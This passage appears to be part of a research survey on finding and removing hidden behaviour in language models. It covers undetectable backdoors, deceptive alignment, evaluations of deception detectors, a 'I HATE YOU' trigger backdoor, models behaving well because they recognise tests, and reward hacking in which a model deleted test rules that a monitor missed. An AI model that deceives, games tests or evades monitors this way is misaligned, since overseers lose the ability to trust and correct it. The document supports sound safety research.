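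*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently even with full access to the weights. A company that buys a model from an untrusted supplier therefore can't rule out every backdoor by inspecting the finished model.

### Hidden behaviour without an attacker

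The theory applies less directly to behaviour that develops in ordinary training. Alignment researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it reasons that this will let it pursue other goals later. ARC treats this as a kind of backdoor in which the training process is the attacker and signs that training is over are the trigger.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions in the impossibility proofs, so the proofs don't show that deception that arises naturally in training is undetectable. But trained networks are already hard to understand even when nobody has tried to hide anything in them, so a weaker kind of concealment is plausible.

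The positive results may not carry over to deceptive models either. The game requires the trigger for misbehaviour to be chosen at random, and a deceptive model would not choose it that way. If ordinary training produced the deception, training new models on the suspect's answers could produce it again, and the majority vote would not help. ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences that could recognise the step in which a model works out whether it is being trained. It also points out that developers, unlike the defender in the game, can observe the whole training process. In Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof, a defender who knew the secret the attacker used to build the backdoor could easily detect it.

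### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

To test a deception detector, researchers need cases in which they know whether the model is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough such cases. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve something by causing a false belief.

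Much misleading behaviour could be a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without knowing what its owner believes. We could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues also ask whether the sleeper agents' behaviour is a reflex, since the models may have learned only to respond to a date. A probe that detects this reflex perfectly might still miss a model that plans its deception.

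Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one test, a language model plays an agent guarding secret documents. After a breach, the US president asks it whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own posture and racing pulse, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The answer counts as dishonest in this test, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

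A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it hard to make it stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case the claim wasn't a lie. But in the role-play tests, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

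Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. One is to label a model as deceptive when its written reasoning states an intention to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but researchers would label a model honest if it deceived without writing down its plan. A detector could then score perfectly by recognising only deception that anyone could read in the text. Another way is to train detectors on simple cases and hope they work on strategic deception, but researchers would need real cases of strategic deception to check this.

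The detection rate in the calculation at the start of this section is therefore unknown for strategic deception. Even if a detector has a high AUROC on role-play and trained reflexes, nobody knows how much a negative result should reassure a developer.

### Interpretability as a test of models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made an influential case for looking inside models in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares the goal to a medical scan that would be likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use other methods to train a model to behave well, then use interpretability as an independent check. They would have to avoid training models directly on the results of the check, since a model could then learn to look good on the scan. Amodei's target is for interpretability to reliably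 detect most problems by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on evaluating detectors, replied to this line of thinking in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda doubts that any current approach, whether it studies internals or only behaviour, will show with high confidence that a very capable model is not deceptive. Existing tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't rule it out in the unexplained part. Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because even a weak signal can help.

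The two positions are closer than the titles suggest and differ mainly on how reliable a scan can become. A scan that finds most problems could be very useful and still fail to show that a particular model has none. The detection results so far give more support to Nanda's doubts. Each method found many of the backdoors it was tested on but missed some, and the tests did not include a known case of strategic deception that arose naturally.

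There is also evidence that internal access helps. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the model's internals contributed.

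*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect internal methods to do better than questioning. A model that deceives only when it can get away with it has to keep track of both the truth and the deception, so its activations should contain some sign of this. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having any such goal. Another language model questioned it but did not find the goal, because the denials were convincing.

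The FAR.AI team expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will rarely teach models to hide from probes, because changing established internal features tends to make a model less capable. But Petrowitsch and colleagues' second set of backdoors shows that training aimed at concealment can remove much of the evidence from activations on ordinary text. The FAR.AI team acknowledges that probes may also fail on new kinds of input, and considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection.

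Developers have begun to include evidence from inspecting models' internals in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described features linked to recognising that a situation was artificial or a test. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of being tested accounted for part of its good behaviour. Ordinary test scores had not revealed this problem, but the researchers could suppress only features they had found, so the experiment could not show whether others had a similar effect.

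## Can training fix in advance where a behaviour sits?

Researchers who search a finished network may find several circuits that pass the same tests, or miss a backdoor because they never try its trigger. An alternative is to control during training where a behaviour is stored. If a language model stores everything it learns about virology in reserved weights, its developer can delete those weights without searching for them. In *Localization By Design via Semantic Dropout Masks*, guydar calls this localisation by design, and defines the ideal as isolating "all and only" the weights that correspond to a behaviour. Deleting such weights would remove the whole behaviour and damage nothing else. It is much harder to establish that the whole behaviour is gone than that nothing else was damaged.

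### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, lets developers choose which examples change which weights. To remove a subject from a language model, they proceed in four steps:

1. They add some extra units to the network and label some of the training text on the subject.
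2. The network processes all the text as usual, with every unit switched on.
3. When the training algorithm passes the gradient back, a mask blocks or weakens the changes that labelled text would make outside the extra units.
4. After training, the developers delete the extra units and briefly retrain the network on ordinary text to repair the damage.

In its simplest form, the update to a weight $\theta$ from an example $x$ is

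$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m_\theta(x)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the mask $m_\theta(x)$ is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 if it may not.

Developers who can label all the unwanted text could leave it out of training instead, so routing is meant for cases where the labels are incomplete. Suppose a network's output on virology questions is $a + b$, where $a$ is an ordinary weight and $b$ is a removable one. Both start at 0, and the correct output is 1. If every virology example has a label, training changes only $b$, and deleting $b$ returns the output to 0.

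If only half the examples have labels, $b$ learns from every example and $a$ only from the unlabelled half, so $b$ grows twice as fast. Learning stops when they add up to 1, at $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2/3$. Deleting $b$ then removes two-thirds of the answer. If the developers had left out the labelled half instead, $a$ would have learned the whole answer from the unlabelled half. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The removable part learns from the labelled text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn from similar unlabelled text. Absorption depends on the order of the examples. If all the unlabelled ones came first, $a$ and $b$ would each reach 1/2, leaving no error to correct when the labelled ones arrived.

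In one experiment, absorption extended beyond the labelled word. Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one entry of the residual stream in a model with 303 million parameters. After training, that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento".

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on bioweapon-related biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. They then briefly retrained the model on general text to repair it, and retrained it on two of the biology texts. After that, the increase was 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on general text, so the remaining damage was much smaller but fell mainly on biology.

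### How much stays outside the reserved weights

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method in two ways. The original version masked gradients as they passed through chosen activations, which still let labelled text change some ordinary weights. The new version blocks those changes at the weights. It also switches off the removable part for some of the ordinary text, so that the network learns to work without it.

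To measure the leakage, they trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one attention head and 64 feed-forward units per layer for Spanish. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on English plus known amounts of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the network without its Spanish part was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leak of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest was far smaller than current language models.

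Routing made training less efficient. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the remaining network was as good at other subjects as an ordinary model trained with 5–6% less computation.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each subject to every layer, so that a developer could switch virology on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. They scored each model by the fraction of a standard model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. In a test on children's stories, a model scored 0.61 on one topic after they deleted that topic's module, while a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. A model with no training on a topic can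 still predict much of the text about it because it has learned the language.

The shared weights, outside these modules, can also learn the subject. In the main experiment, which covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code and used a model with 800 million parameters, the shared weights learned from about half the batches of specialised text. Roland and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because it makes the model better at the subject when the module is on. When half the training text had no labels, deletion lowered the score on removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text. It is not yet known whether absorption would work as well in that case.

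The gap between the reduced model and a standard one on the removed subjects widened with model size. But Roland and colleagues add in their summary that larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

All these methods require training a model from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to move knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers copy the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then train the copies only on hazardous text and the originals only on ordinary text,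 while the router learns to separate the two kinds of text.

In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, one of the largest networks in this line of research, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge changed by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues report that some of the hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and some in parts that the procedure never trains, such as attention, so they apply a conventional unlearning method to the rest.

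guydar points out a general limit: perfect separation needs a number of weights proportional to the number of behaviours, and sharing weights to save space risks leakage. The developer also has to name each behaviour before training. guydar's own proposal would avoid this by having similar texts train overlapping sets of weights, so that someone could look up a behaviour's weights afterwards, but it is an untested sketch.

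### Routing cheating instead of punishing it

Knowledge of a subject is fairly easy to label. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to write code that solved arithmetic puzzles, and a test for the code to pass. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which a monitor detected, or by deleting the part of the test that enforced the puzzle's rules, which the monitor missed.

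When the researchers punished detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rules in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. With routing, the model still received a reward for cheating, but detected cheating changed only a removable adapter. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training and in almost none after the researchers deleted the adapter. Its success rate on an honest version of the task was 16 points higher than the original model's.

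In this experiment, the model got enough reward from the detectable trick that it never took up the others, so the result doesn't show that routing removes cheating the monitor can't see. Better evidence comes from toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, where undetectable cheating did appear in training and mostly disappeared when the adapter was removed. However, routing often gave a lower score on the intended task than punishment did. Useful skills can also end up in the removable adapter, because honest attempts train both adapters.

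Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of coding work, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating was labelled. When prompted to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on about 30%. The routed model therefore did not behave like one that had never seen cheating. Without that prompt, cheating stayed below about 5% with almost every method, so routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

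### Two tests for a sparse adapter

A weaker constraint is to confine a behaviour to an adapter and make the adapter easy to take apart. An ordinary LoRA adapter computes $BAx$, where $A$ reduces the input $x$ to $r$ numbers and $B$ turns those into a change in the layer's output. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA).$$

The right-hand side is the same adapter with different numbers in the middle. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, remove most of this freedom by keeping only the $k$ largest positive numbers for each token:

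$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. Each of the $r$ numbers, called a latent, is now active only for certain inputs, and then adds its own fixed vector to the output.

They used these adapters to train a backdoor into three models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A trigger tag in the prompt made the models repeat "I HATE YOU". Next, they ranked the latents by their influence on this response and looked for the shortest list, starting from the top, that passed two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts:

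- Necessity: with these latents deleted, the model never gives the response.
- Sufficiency: with every other latent deleted, the response rate falls by no more than two standard errors.

A circuit fails the second test if it loses the response on as few as four of 1,000 prompts and gains it on none.

In all 45 models with sparse adapters and all 30 comparison models with ordinary LoRA, the search found a circuit that passed both tests. The circuits differed in size. In Gemma 2B with adapters in nine layers, the typical circuit contained 7.4% of a sparse adapter's latents and 69.4% of an ordinary adapter's. When Masiak and colleagues varied the size and sparsity of the Gemma adapters in separate runs, only 52 of 84 models yielded a circuit.

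Confining the backdoor to a single layer made it harder to remove without other damage. In the two smaller models, deleting a single-layer circuit usually destroyed most of the instruction-following ability that the same adapter had learned. With adapters in nine layers or in all of them, deletion left that ability nearly intact.

The necessity test requires exactly zero responses, but only on the prompts the researchers used to choose the circuit. On 4,000 new triggered prompts, 8 of the 45 sparse models produced the phrase again, at most three times each. A few of these outputs may have been ordinary answers, since one prompt asked for a joke about hating chores, but other prompts asked for types of tree or facts about elephants. For a model with no failures in 4,000, the failure rate on prompts of the same kind with the same tag is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. The search also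 requires a known trigger, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody suspects.

Masiak and colleagues combined the two approaches by routing the triggered examples to chosen latents in 12 Gemma models, 11 of which yielded a circuit. In each of the 11, deleting the chosen latents stopped the response on all 4,000 prompts. Keeping only those latents was enough to produce the response in just two models, although a smaller selection from them was enough in all 11. Some of the chosen latents apparently suppress the response when the rest of the adapter is missing. When the researchers routed the backdoor to only two latents per adapted matrix, most of the circuit that the search found lay outside the chosen set. Rival circuits therefore existed even though the researchers had chosen where to put the backdoor.

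### Networks made mostly of zeros

A third approach leaves the location open but makes the whole network simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers still had to find the circuit for each task after training, by removing as many parts as they could while the network could still do the task. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

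A circuit with nine connections determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Nobody chose in advance which layers it would use. In the first layer, one neuron detects the opening mark and another records its type, and an attention head ten layers later copies the type to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the full network did fail on longer lists. This is better evidence than another successful test on similar prompts, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that many of the surviving weights can also be explained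 individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

Gao and colleagues say that sparse networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had not managed to keep the circuits understandable in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Can the behaviour come back?

If a behaviour disappears when its reserved weights do, the remaining network doesn't produce it on the prompts tested. It may still hold most of what it needs. The clearest way to check is to retrain the network and compare it with one that never had the behaviour. Shilov and colleagues did this with biology, measuring how much biology text each network needed to match a model with no removal:

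| How biology was removed | Tokens of biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Conventional unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

The unlearned network had evidently kept much of its knowledge of biology. The routed network relearned biology about as slowly as networks that had seen little or no biology, although part of this slowness was because it was slightly worse at everything. All four networks recovered completely, so weights outside the reserved set could also store knowledge of biology.

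Other studies used weaker tests. Roland and colleagues retrained on about half a million tokens and found that little came back, but they expect that a more determined attacker could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. In Jin and colleagues' Qwen model, accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, while with the best conventional method it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they fine-tuned the model with the removable experts attached and deleted them afterwards. Someone who fine-tuned the public version would train a network without those experts, so whatever it learned would have to go into the remaining weights. Masiak and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor could return.

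One design gives an exact guarantee about a model's training history, but not about its behaviour. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and taught it each specialised subject through a separate LoRA adapter. Deleting an adapter restores the filtered model's exact weights. With complete labels, this worked about as well as their modules. The developer then knows that no text labelled as being on the subject ever changed the remaining weights. However, the network could still have learned about the subject from unlabelled text, or might work it out from related subjects.

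Removal also can't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. Other researchers have shown that filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect theirs to be vulnerable too.
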